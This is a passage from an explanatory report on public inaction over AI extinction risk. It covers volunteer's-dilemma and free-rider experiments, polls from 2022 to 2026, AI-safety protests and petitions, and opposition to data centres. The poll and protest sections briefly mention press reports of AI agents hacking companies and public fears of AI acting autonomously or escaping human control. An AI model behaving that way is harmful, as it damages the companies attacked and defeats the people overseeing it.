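| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Predicted | Volunteered at €8 | Predicted |
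|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one payment would have covered everybody, and the group still earned 90% of the most it could have made. Groups of three did worse. A third had no volunteer at the lower cost, and 59% had none at the higher cost.

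The game can also produce a bystander effect without the confusion in the smoke-filled room. In an experiment in Copenhagen, Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, gave "victims" 20 points and took away one every second until a bystander spent four points to stop the loss. Everyone knew how much help the victim needed. When there was only one bystander, 61% chose to help immediately, compared with 18% when there were two and 11% when there were four. Most of the others chose to wait a while in case somebody else helped first. The share who would never help rose from 25% to 35%, but the share of victims who got help also rose, from 75% to 98%. Campos-Mercade thinks around 30% of people never help, and that a group of four is unlikely to consist only of them.

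People do not always volunteer less in larger groups. For the field experiment in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people online to check comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do another batch. One volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, with no significant difference, although 93% of workers could recall their team's size. Team size did have an effect when the researchers told workers that the extra work had no purpose beyond the money.

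Workers who thought that a teammate would probably volunteer were also more likely to volunteer, whereas players in Diekmann's game should be less likely to. This makes it harder to infer why people are inactive from how they react to news about others. Someone who learns that few people are working on AI risk may do less, even if she believes the work is useful, because she follows what others do.

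These experiments suggest that strategic waiting doesn't fully explain the gap between awareness and action. If a fifth of the American adults who call AI a possible threat to human survival did something about it, that would be nearly 40 million people. Unlike people worried about AI, the laboratory players knew that the benefit was real, knew what to do, and could do it in a few minutes for a few euros.

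### Free riding when each contribution adds a little

The economist Mancur Olson described a related problem in a 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*. His encyclopedia article *collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer benefits from the tariff whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for it, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. In a group of a million identical members, each receives a millionth of the benefit of anything he does for the group.

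Diekmann's volunteer would act if she knew that nobody else would, but Olson's farmer would still keep his money, because his dues would achieve so little on their own. If nobody contributes, there may strictly speaking be no free riders, since nothing is being produced for them to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this case "non-production".

Protection from unfriendly AI is a public good because nobody could restrict it to those who had paid for it, and one person's protection would not reduce anyone else's. In a statement reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of scientists called on governments to recognise it as one.

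Timing affects whether inactive people are free riding at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is not a free rider problem between individuals, because people who are old and rich today would not be better off if they all cut their emissions. Most of the harm will fall on later generations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in 2150 would likewise be no better off if everyone acted to prevent it. If she expects the danger within ten years, she benefits from other people's efforts and has a selfish reason to want them to succeed.

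In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested Olson's argument with groups of up to 100 people, spread across four connected laboratories in Germany. In each of ten rounds, players received €1.20 and could put any part of it into a common pot. In the harshest version, every euro in the pot paid two cents to each member of the group, including the giver. In a group of 100, a player who gave a euro therefore lost 98 cents, while the group as a whole received €2.

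Players in the groups of 60 and 100 gave between 26% and 39% of their money in the first round. By the tenth, they gave between 3% and 8%. Groups of eight, in which each member received 25 cents for every euro contributed, started at 42% and ended at 13%. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was too pessimistic about large groups. The early rounds support that conclusion, but the later ones fit Olson's view better. A campaign that has to last for years can't rely on goodwill that mostly disappears within a 90-minute session. Some of the decline may come from people's dislike of being a "sucker" who pays while others don't.

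Olson thought that large groups could overcome the problem with selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Campaigns about AI can offer little beyond companionship and social approval. Organisation itself may still help. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that even a simple organisation can give a very large group a significant chance of success where an unorganised one would have almost none.

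### A tiny chance of saving everyone

Olson's farmer cares about his own income, but the calculation is different for people who care about others. Suppose that Ruth, the bookkeeper, can do something that has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. If she would pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, and she counts only her own life, the action is worth ten cents to her. If she also values the lives of 99 friends and relatives as highly as her own, it is worth $10. If she values everyone equally, she would count all 80 lives that the action would save in expectation (8 billion divided by 100 million). A malaria charity that saved one life for every $5,000 would need $400,000 to save that many.

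The probability is less arbitrary than it looks. If a million people together reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would have reduced it by an average of one in 100 million.

But nobody can measure such a small chance, and Ruth's effort could just as well be worth a thousandth as much. It could also do harm, if a clumsy campaign discredited the cause or publicity about powerful AI attracted more investors to it. If the harm is as likely and as large as the benefit, the expected lives saved and lost cancel out. One reply, which seems right, is that the effects of a vote or a letter to a senator are uncertain too, so the sensible response is to look for evidence about which efforts work. But until somebody has shown that the million people would achieve their percentage point, multiplying by 8 billion settles very little.

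Other critics object to letting tiny probabilities decide anything. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the stranger can name a number large enough to outweigh her doubts. Some philosophers conclude that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

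If a million people followed this rule and each ignored a one in 100 million chance of making a difference, they would together give up a percentage point. People also often act on small probabilities. An American driver's chance of being killed on a ten-mile trip is roughly one in ten million, and most drivers still wear a seat belt. A defender of the rule can answer that the protection from a seat belt adds up over thousands of trips, while Ruth's effort is a single gamble that will almost certainly achieve nothing. This answer is weaker when a large group decides together what to do. AI risk also differs from the mugging because people who worry about it think that one person's influence on the danger is tiny, but not that the danger itself is remote.

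Even if Ruth accepts the figure of 80 lives, it doesn't follow that she must act. She could reasonably put her own family first, or prefer to save one life for certain.

### Leaving AI risk to specialists

AI risk involves several kinds of collective problem. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises de Neufville and Seth Baum's review of research on the subject. They distinguished problems in which individual and collective interests conflict from those in which they mostly align, and problems that one actor can solve from those that need many.

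Some technical work resembles Diekmann's game. If one team finds a reliable way to detect hidden aims in an AI system and publishes it, nobody else has to discover it. Political pressure is closer to Olson's problem, since it builds up from many small contributions. A race between AI developers can be almost the opposite of Diekmann's game, because a single company that refuses to hold back may endanger everyone. De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and voluntary self-organisation as remedies, and concluded that none would solve every problem alone. Regulation would spare the public from organising restraint voluntarily, but somebody must first campaign for the law, which presents the same difficulty as the farmers' tariff.

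Diekmann's game also helps explain why most people should leave technical work to specialists. Its best outcomes occur when one person acts and the rest don't, and a profession helps bring this about because everyone knows whose job it is. Ruth might need years of training to become a mediocre AI researcher, and her clients would lose a good bookkeeper. If she wants more research, she would probably do better to keep her job and help pay a talented researcher.

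This argument works only if the specialists exist, there are enough of them, and somebody pays them. They exist, but their field is small compared with the AI industry. If a problem needed 10,000 researchers and had 2,000, Ruth would be right to think that people were working on it but wrong to conclude that it didn't need more.

Paying the specialists brings back the free rider problem. Bridge inspectors get their salaries from taxes, which nobody can opt out of, but AI safety research depends heavily on AI companies and philanthropists. Olson observed that the group member who wants a public good most will often provide some of it alone, but only as much as suits that member, while everyone else pays nothing. AI companies have good commercial reasons to fund research that makes their products more reliable, but much weaker reasons to fund research that might show they should stop building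 them.

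## What the public believes about AI risk: the polls of 2022 to 2026

Polls can separately measure awareness of AI risk, concern about it, and its salience, which is how high it ranks among a person's worries. In the United States in 2026, about a third of people named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, about three-quarters said they were concerned, and about one in a hundred named technology as the country's most important problem.

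### Naming AI unprompted

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest result of a survey that this Dutch nonprofit has repeated since December 2022. The nonprofit asks roughly 300 American adults to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who include AI as aware. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.

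| Survey | Named AI | Average rise per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.3 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.5 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | about 1.3 points |

With 300 people, chance can move a figure three to five points either way. The rise from 24% to 34% is too large to attribute confidently to chance, but the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. In May 2023, during that slow year, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say this was apparently the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to the risk. But the statement seems to have done little to make people think of AI when the Observatory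 asked about extinction the following spring.

The Observatory thinks the rise in 2026 may be due to faster progress in AI, "the rogue AI summer" and the media attention it drew. It suggests that awareness is now growing about as fast as it did after the release of ChatGPT. The monthly averages are consistent with this, though both are based on small samples.

The Observatory finds its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its users spend a lot of time online and have probably heard more about AI than the average American. Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves, so the Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more reliable because the same problems affected every round.

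The survey counts people who have heard of the danger only if they also rank it highly. It leaves out someone who has read three books about unfriendly AI but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are likelier to kill everyone, while including someone who considers extinction almost impossible and writes "robots" to fill the third line. The share of people who know that somebody claims the risk exists must be higher than 34%. In a poll of several countries by the research firm Public First, many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, according to GZERO Media (2026).

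### Concern once a pollster raises the subject

Several American polls appeared in September and October 2026, soon after a run of alarming news. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

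In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll at the end of the month, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%.

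Some of this worry may fade with the headlines, but much of it seems to predate them. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84% of likely voters surveyed in June, before most of the alarming news, agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addressed it.

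Polls from before 2026 are harder to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% "in various polls", citing as examples a British government survey from 2023 and a five-country survey from 2025. Two surveys of different populations can't establish that concern was steady in any one country, and Trippenbach and colleagues mention other polls in which worry about harm from AI seemed to be falling. American concern has probably risen since then, but polls that asked different people different questions can't show by how much.

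Far more people express concern about AI when asked than name it unprompted as a cause of extinction. Even if everyone who names it is also concerned, more than half of Quinnipiac's 73% would not have listed it. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the Observatory ran its survey before the September news and Quinnipiac ran its poll afterwards. But many people evidently agree that AI could threaten human survival when somebody suggests it and don't otherwise think about it, so they are unlikely to look for a petition.

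The 17% in Politico's poll who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity are more puzzling. They represent about 45 million American adults. If one in a hundred marched, the crowd would number 450,000. Perhaps they meant only that AI will certainly be able to destroy humanity, or picked the strongest answer to express how much they dislike AI. If they meant it literally, one of the obstacles other than disbelief must explain why so few of them protest.

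### How the wording moves the answers

Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably say yes, since few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The survey of voters that Jain reported asked how likely extinction was, and 27% called it likely. That is far fewer than the 73% who were concerned, but the two results are consistent.

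Concerned people may also have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking mainly of terrorists or governments using AI, rather than of unfriendly AI, although many people no doubt fear both.

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation, had voters choose between pairs of policies. In one pair, the choice was between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. In another, it was between the same ban and mandatory safety standards.

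| Pollster | Proposal for a halt | Alternative | Share choosing a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico | Outright pause | Continuing to build powerful AI | 48% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

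Support for the ban fell from 63% of voters to 21% when they could choose standards instead, so a campaigner for the ban and a lobbyist against it could both cite accurate figures. Most people seem to want something between a halt and no limits at all. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, and CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, shows the same effect. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre that operated without AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban one that came with safety requirements and job protections. Nearly half of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, according to a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make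 Their Lives Worse*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites another poll, in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

Support for oversight in general is much firmer. The AI Policy Institute tried eight ways of asking about it. The least popular version, in which the government would test leading models for threats to national security, had 59% support. The most popular, a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, had 78% in favour of standards. Support was even higher when voters were asked to agree or disagree with a statement. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, so the real margin is probably narrower.

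Even so, wording alone probably didn't produce a lead of 82 to 8. Otto, who wrote up the Observatory's December 2025 survey, thought a majority was still unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at extinction. The June figures suggest that Otto was too pessimistic about what people would accept, though people may accept a rule that a pollster proposes without ever asking a politician for it.

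Polls agree less about differences between groups than about overall totals. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found greater concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, and the AI Policy Institute surveyed only likely voters who had signed up for online panels, so neither result is a reliable guide to which generation to recruit.

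The gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. The AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans within about six points of each other on its main safety questions. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

Women were more worried than men in the AI Policy Institute's survey, by 65% to 47%. Trippenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in five countries, and found that people with lower incomes were also more worried. If this also holds for the risk of losing control of AI, the people most concerned often have the least money to donate and the least freedom to take time off work for a rally.

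### Where AI ranks among other problems

Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that hopes to mobilise the public on AI. For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. This finding is fairly credible because Seismic would have liked to find a public already demanding action.

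Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since 2022, through several well-publicised warnings and a summit of world leaders. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

More than a year later, after much more alarming news about AI, the ranking had hardly changed. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers don't read out a list, and people can give more than one answer. In July 2026, less than half a percent named the advancement of computers or technology, which is at most about five of the 1,200 people interviewed (Gallup, 2026). The figure was 1% in both August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September,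 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration.

Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, before Amodei's essay, so the poll may have missed most of the reaction to it. Other polls from later in the autumn make a large jump in concern about AI unlikely. In early October, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported on a Pew Research Center survey in which the economy was voters' top issue in the midterm elections. At the end of the month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities. EconoTimes reported that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the vote on 3 November.

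Gallup's categories may miss some of the worry about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less secure, and a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot would probably say "unemployment". But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so that category can include few such workers.

An issue can rank low on Gallup's list and still have a large movement behind it. Just 1% named the environment or climate change in September, the same share as technology, yet environmental groups have many members and a long record of winning laws. A small minority who care intensely can sustain a campaign. The 1% who named technology represent more than two million adults, although Gallup's figure is too rough to distinguish one million from four. Low salience is a better explanation for why most concerned people do nothing than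 for why so few of the most worried act.

People can also fear something greatly without ranking it as a priority. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, published that October, more people were afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money for the future. Yet the cost of living dominated the election. People can tell a survey they fear many things, but to choose a priority they have to put something else lower. Ruth, the bookkeeper in Ohio, may find AI more frightening than her grocery bill, but she pays the bill every week and knows which politicians to blame for it.

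### Who people think should act

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, two in three said it had done too little. This view was held by 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, so ScienceBlog exaggerates when it describes Democrats, independents and Republicans as agreeing "in roughly equal measure". Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

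Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and want the companies held to outside safety standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Nearly three in four Americans said technology companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm from AI, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Quinnipiac also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

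These answers support the explanation that people leave the responsibility to others, but they don't prove it. The pollsters offered government and companies as the parties who might act, but didn't ask people whether they had a duty to push for action themselves. Someone who says the government should regulate AI may then write to a senator, or may leave the matter to the government.

Americans want the government to protect them from AI, but they have little confidence in it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought that either party would do better. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, they name the government most often.

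In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, a majority of American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and a majority wanted more control. This is somewhat different from feeling powerless against an existential risk, since a nurse may have no say over the software her hospital buys and still believe that her vote can affect national policy.

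### Does ignorance make people trust the government?

In their 2012 paper *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, the psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay proposed a reason people may avoid learning about the problems that affect them most. Someone who doesn't understand a complex issue feels dependent on the government to manage it. Depending on an incompetent government would be frightening, so the person comes to trust the government more, and then avoids information that might disturb that trust.

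Shepherd and Kay tested parts of this sequence in several experiments. People who read a complicated description of the economy felt more helpless than people who read a simple one, trusted the government more to manage the economy, and had less desire to learn about it. In another experiment, people who felt they knew little about oil supplies avoided bad news on the subject, especially when a shortage seemed close. The LessWrong post on large-scale problems applied this same pattern to existential risk.

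Shepherd and Kay's account only partly describes Americans' response to AI. AI would seem an ideal case, being both complex and frightening, and the public does look to the government, but without much trust. The account predicts that people who feel out of their depth will reassure themselves that Washington has the matter under control, yet two-thirds of the country say the government has done too little.

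This does not refute the theory, because the experiments compared groups of people, while polls measure overall levels. Reading about AI's complexity might raise someone's trust in the government from very low to fairly low, and she would still tell a pollster that she disapproved. People may also feel less ignorant about AI than the theory requires. In the Annenberg survey, nearly eight in ten said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and about two-thirds had used it several times in the past month.

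The evidence on avoidance is mixed too. Few people searched for "AI extinction", but they may have been avoiding the subject or just not interested in it. Searches for "AI regulation" went up amid the reports of suicides in 2025, even though those reports were bad news. Complexity may discourage people more than bad news does, since a parent needs no technical knowledge to understand a story about a teenager and a chatbot. Researchers could test this by giving people either a simple or a complicated account of how AI might escape human control, then measuring their trust in the government and offering them more to read.

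Distrust has two opposite effects on whether people act. A citizen who trusts nobody in charge has less reason to assume that somebody competent is already dealing with AI, but also less reason to expect that a letter to Congress will achieve anything. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also mentioned *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

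## Marches, petitions and data-centre fights: what the public has done

Public action on AI ranges from signing a statement, which takes a minute, to putting a degree on hold. Far more people have signed a statement than have made a large sacrifice.

### Signatures and letters

ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, has collected more than 200,000 signatures on a statement that AI threatens human extinction. The statement asks the signer's government to introduce binding rules immediately to prevent the development of dangerous AI models. People in any country can sign, but even if every signer were American, they would make up only about one in a thousand of the roughly 195 million American adults who, by Quinnipiac's figures, are concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

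Other campaigns have similar texts for people to sign. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invites people to sign a demand called Freeze AI Now. One person can sign all of these, so adding up the signatures would count the keenest people several times.

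Signing a petition takes almost no effort, so a signature shows little about how strongly someone believes in the danger. It is more useful to the campaign as a way to reach the signer again. ControlAI's signing page also offers a newsletter, a Discord chat server and a social media account, none of which takes much more effort to join or follow than signing did.

Contacting a legislator takes more effort, and some campaigners train people to do it. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to halt development of the most advanced AI until developers know how to make it safe. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a PauseAI conference where volunteers learned to lobby, made signs and heard from local organisers who had kept following up with their representatives. After another PauseAI event, several participants met their own members of the European Parliament, according to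 *One year of PauseAI UK*. Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, would need this kind of help if she were willing to write to Congress but did not know what to ask for.

### Protests

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One was Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the other man had organised it. Protests have since grown, though not everywhere.

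| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI, London | 2 |
| May 2024 | Outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About 12 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, Britain | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 |
| 20 October 2026 | Outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

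The February figure is the most reliable. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak crowd at 300, and PauseAI (2026) claimed only slightly more. Pull the Plug, a new British group that helped to organise the march, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), published on a small AI news site, is the source of the November figure, which matches the thousand that Ciudad CCS reported at a London march that autumn. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) described the December march for *Socialist Worker*, which sympathised with the marchers and had no obvious reason to understate their number.

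Protests have grown much less in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. KQED counted about a dozen people outside OpenAI in 2024 and about two dozen in October 2026, after the most alarming month of AI news so far. Activists had also rallied outside the city's Dreamforce technology conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

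Many more people signed up with PauseAI after September's news than came to its rally two months later. According to Foot, tens of thousands signed up within days of the resignation at Anthropic and press reports that AI agents had hacked companies. About 1,000 people came to the rally. If 20,000 had signed up and everyone at the rally was one of them, 19 in 20 stayed away. Some of them must live too far away to attend, and others may have lost interest by November. Still, the cost explanation predicts a drop that steep between signing up and turning out.

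Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has offered another reason for small crowds. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes her as saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Her explanation fits a movement that began among researchers and programmers, but it fits the February march less well, since the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about that week's biggest AI story hadn't been following it.

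A few people have done far more than march. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because a short PauseAI protest he had attended seemed too easy to ignore. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who has put her astrophysics studies at the University of Leicester on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. She thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years, and says she cries about it a few times a week. Her case suggests that a firm belief in a near danger can lead someone to make a large sacrifice. But journalists seek out activists, and nobody has profiled the people who share Rehman's forecast and continued their studies.

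PauseAI's turnout roughly tripled between February and November. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach a million around the start of 2031. Two figures are a weak basis for a forecast, and the September news may have given the November rally a one-time boost.

### How many of the worried take part

Nobody seems to have published a national headcount for the walkout of 20 October, but the share of concerned adults who took part must have been small. If the 50 rallies that KQED reported drew an average of 100 people each, four times the San Francisco turnout, the total was 5,000, or roughly one in every 39,000 concerned adults. If they averaged 1,000 people each, it would still be one in 3,900.

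These ratios make the public look more passive about AI than it is. They cover a single weekday and leave out everyone who signed a petition, donated or wrote a letter. They should also be compared with turnout for other causes, because nearly everyone who supports a cause does not attend its protests.

Irreplaceable takes the campaign for a nuclear freeze as its model, and puts the crowd that filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982 at one million. The United States then had about 170 million adults, and polls found that around seven in ten supported a freeze. So about one supporter in 120 marched, on one of the largest days of protest in American history. The share of supporters who joined the AI walkout was about 300 times smaller.

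The freeze campaign was also young. The arms control researcher Randall Forsberg had written its founding appeal only two years earlier, whereas PauseAI is more than three years old. But freeze campaigners could draw on churches, unions and peace groups that had opposed nuclear weapons for decades, and the public knew pictures of Hiroshima. The school strikes for the climate grew even faster. Greta Thunberg sat alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and by the following March organisers were counting more than a million strikers in a day. The strikers, too, were joining a cause that environmental groups had long been building. The AI protests are therefore small even compared with other young campaigns, but they began with fewer organisations behind them.

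That is changing. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. Its 18 partners in the walkout included the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. These groups can reach members who would never come across an AI safety forum, though they had only two months before the walkout to do it.

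Large crowds don't guarantee success either. Irreplaceable credits the 1982 march with making Washington and Moscow step back from the brink, but neither government adopted the freeze, and their treaty banning medium-range missiles came five years later. Small protests can achieve a lot for their size. Insulate Britain, a climate group, angered the public by blocking main roads, but the research group Social Change Lab credits it with drawing much more attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then won policy changes.

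### The fight over data centres

Opponents of data centres have mobilised far more people than anyone campaigning about the risk of extinction from AI. One petition against a proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That is more than twice as many as ControlAI has collected worldwide.

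Most figures on this opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups | States with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | | $64 billion | 142 | 24 |
| Whole of 2025 | | $156 billion | 396 | 42 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 | 49 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 | 49 |

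The 2025 total comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, and Fortune (2026) reported the number of groups at the end of that year. In the spring of 2026, the value of disrupted projects fell by almost half, and the number of groups, which had doubled in the winter, barely rose. But the projects disrupted that spring amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the same period.

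Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If that split still holds, developers may yet build most of what the table counts. 10a Labs also sells advice on political risks to data-centre projects, so it has a commercial reason to make those risks look serious.

Legislators have noticed the opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted more than 300 state bills about data centres in the first six weeks of the year. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. By June, New York had passed a statewide moratorium, and Engelfried's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) described a movement winning in both Democratic and Republican areas.

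The dispute near Great Torrington, a small town in north Devon, shows why this cause attracts supporters so well. The company XLinks wants to build a huge data centre and battery storage site there, and residents know who the developer is and where the site would be. Murden quotes a farmer and local councillor who worries about the water supply after a severe drought, although XLinks says its cooling system would not drain the supply. A campaigner says hundreds of people have attended public meetings, and 35 travelled to London by coach for the December march.

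People who oppose a data centre can usually try to influence a planning decision before a set deadline. If officials reject the application, the opponents know they have won, and people in other towns learn that winning is possible. A few hundred objectors are also a large crowd for a small council. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the campaign needs fewer contributors, so each is more likely to make a difference, and each has something of her own to protect. Ruth might pay for a nearby data centre through her electricity bill. A resident told local media, in a remark that Fortune reprinted, that the cost of new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer".

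Extinction risk offers almost none of this. Nobody knows when extinction might happen, and no council will vote on whether to permit it. A campaigner who helps prevent it may never know, because the world will look the same as if the danger had never been real.

Local opponents can still lose. A campaigner against a data centre planned for Brick Lane, in east London, told the December rally that a government minister had disregarded objections from residents and the local council.

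People don't oppose data centres only because they are personally affected, though. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). Half a million signatures against one project in Tennessee also suggest opposition from far beyond the neighbourhood. People who sign from a distance may be worried about their own bills or about AI in general. Either way, a data centre gives them something specific to oppose.

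Few opponents of data centres are acting on the risk from unfriendly AI. Data Center Watch lists their usual concerns as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Blocking a data centre could still slow AI development, since companies need these buildings to train and run their models. But a developer can often try another county or country. The largest American technology companies have allocated $725 billion to capital spending this year, most of it for data centres, so they can afford to look elsewhere.

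### The midterm elections

Voting is one of the easiest things a worried citizen can do, and on 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. But a vote is an imprecise way to express a view about AI, because a candidate who wants to slow AI down also has positions on the issues that mattered more to most voters. In Jain's survey, 6% placed AI among their top two issues. That is roughly the upper limit on the share who might have voted mainly on AI, and some of them will have been thinking about jobs or data centres.

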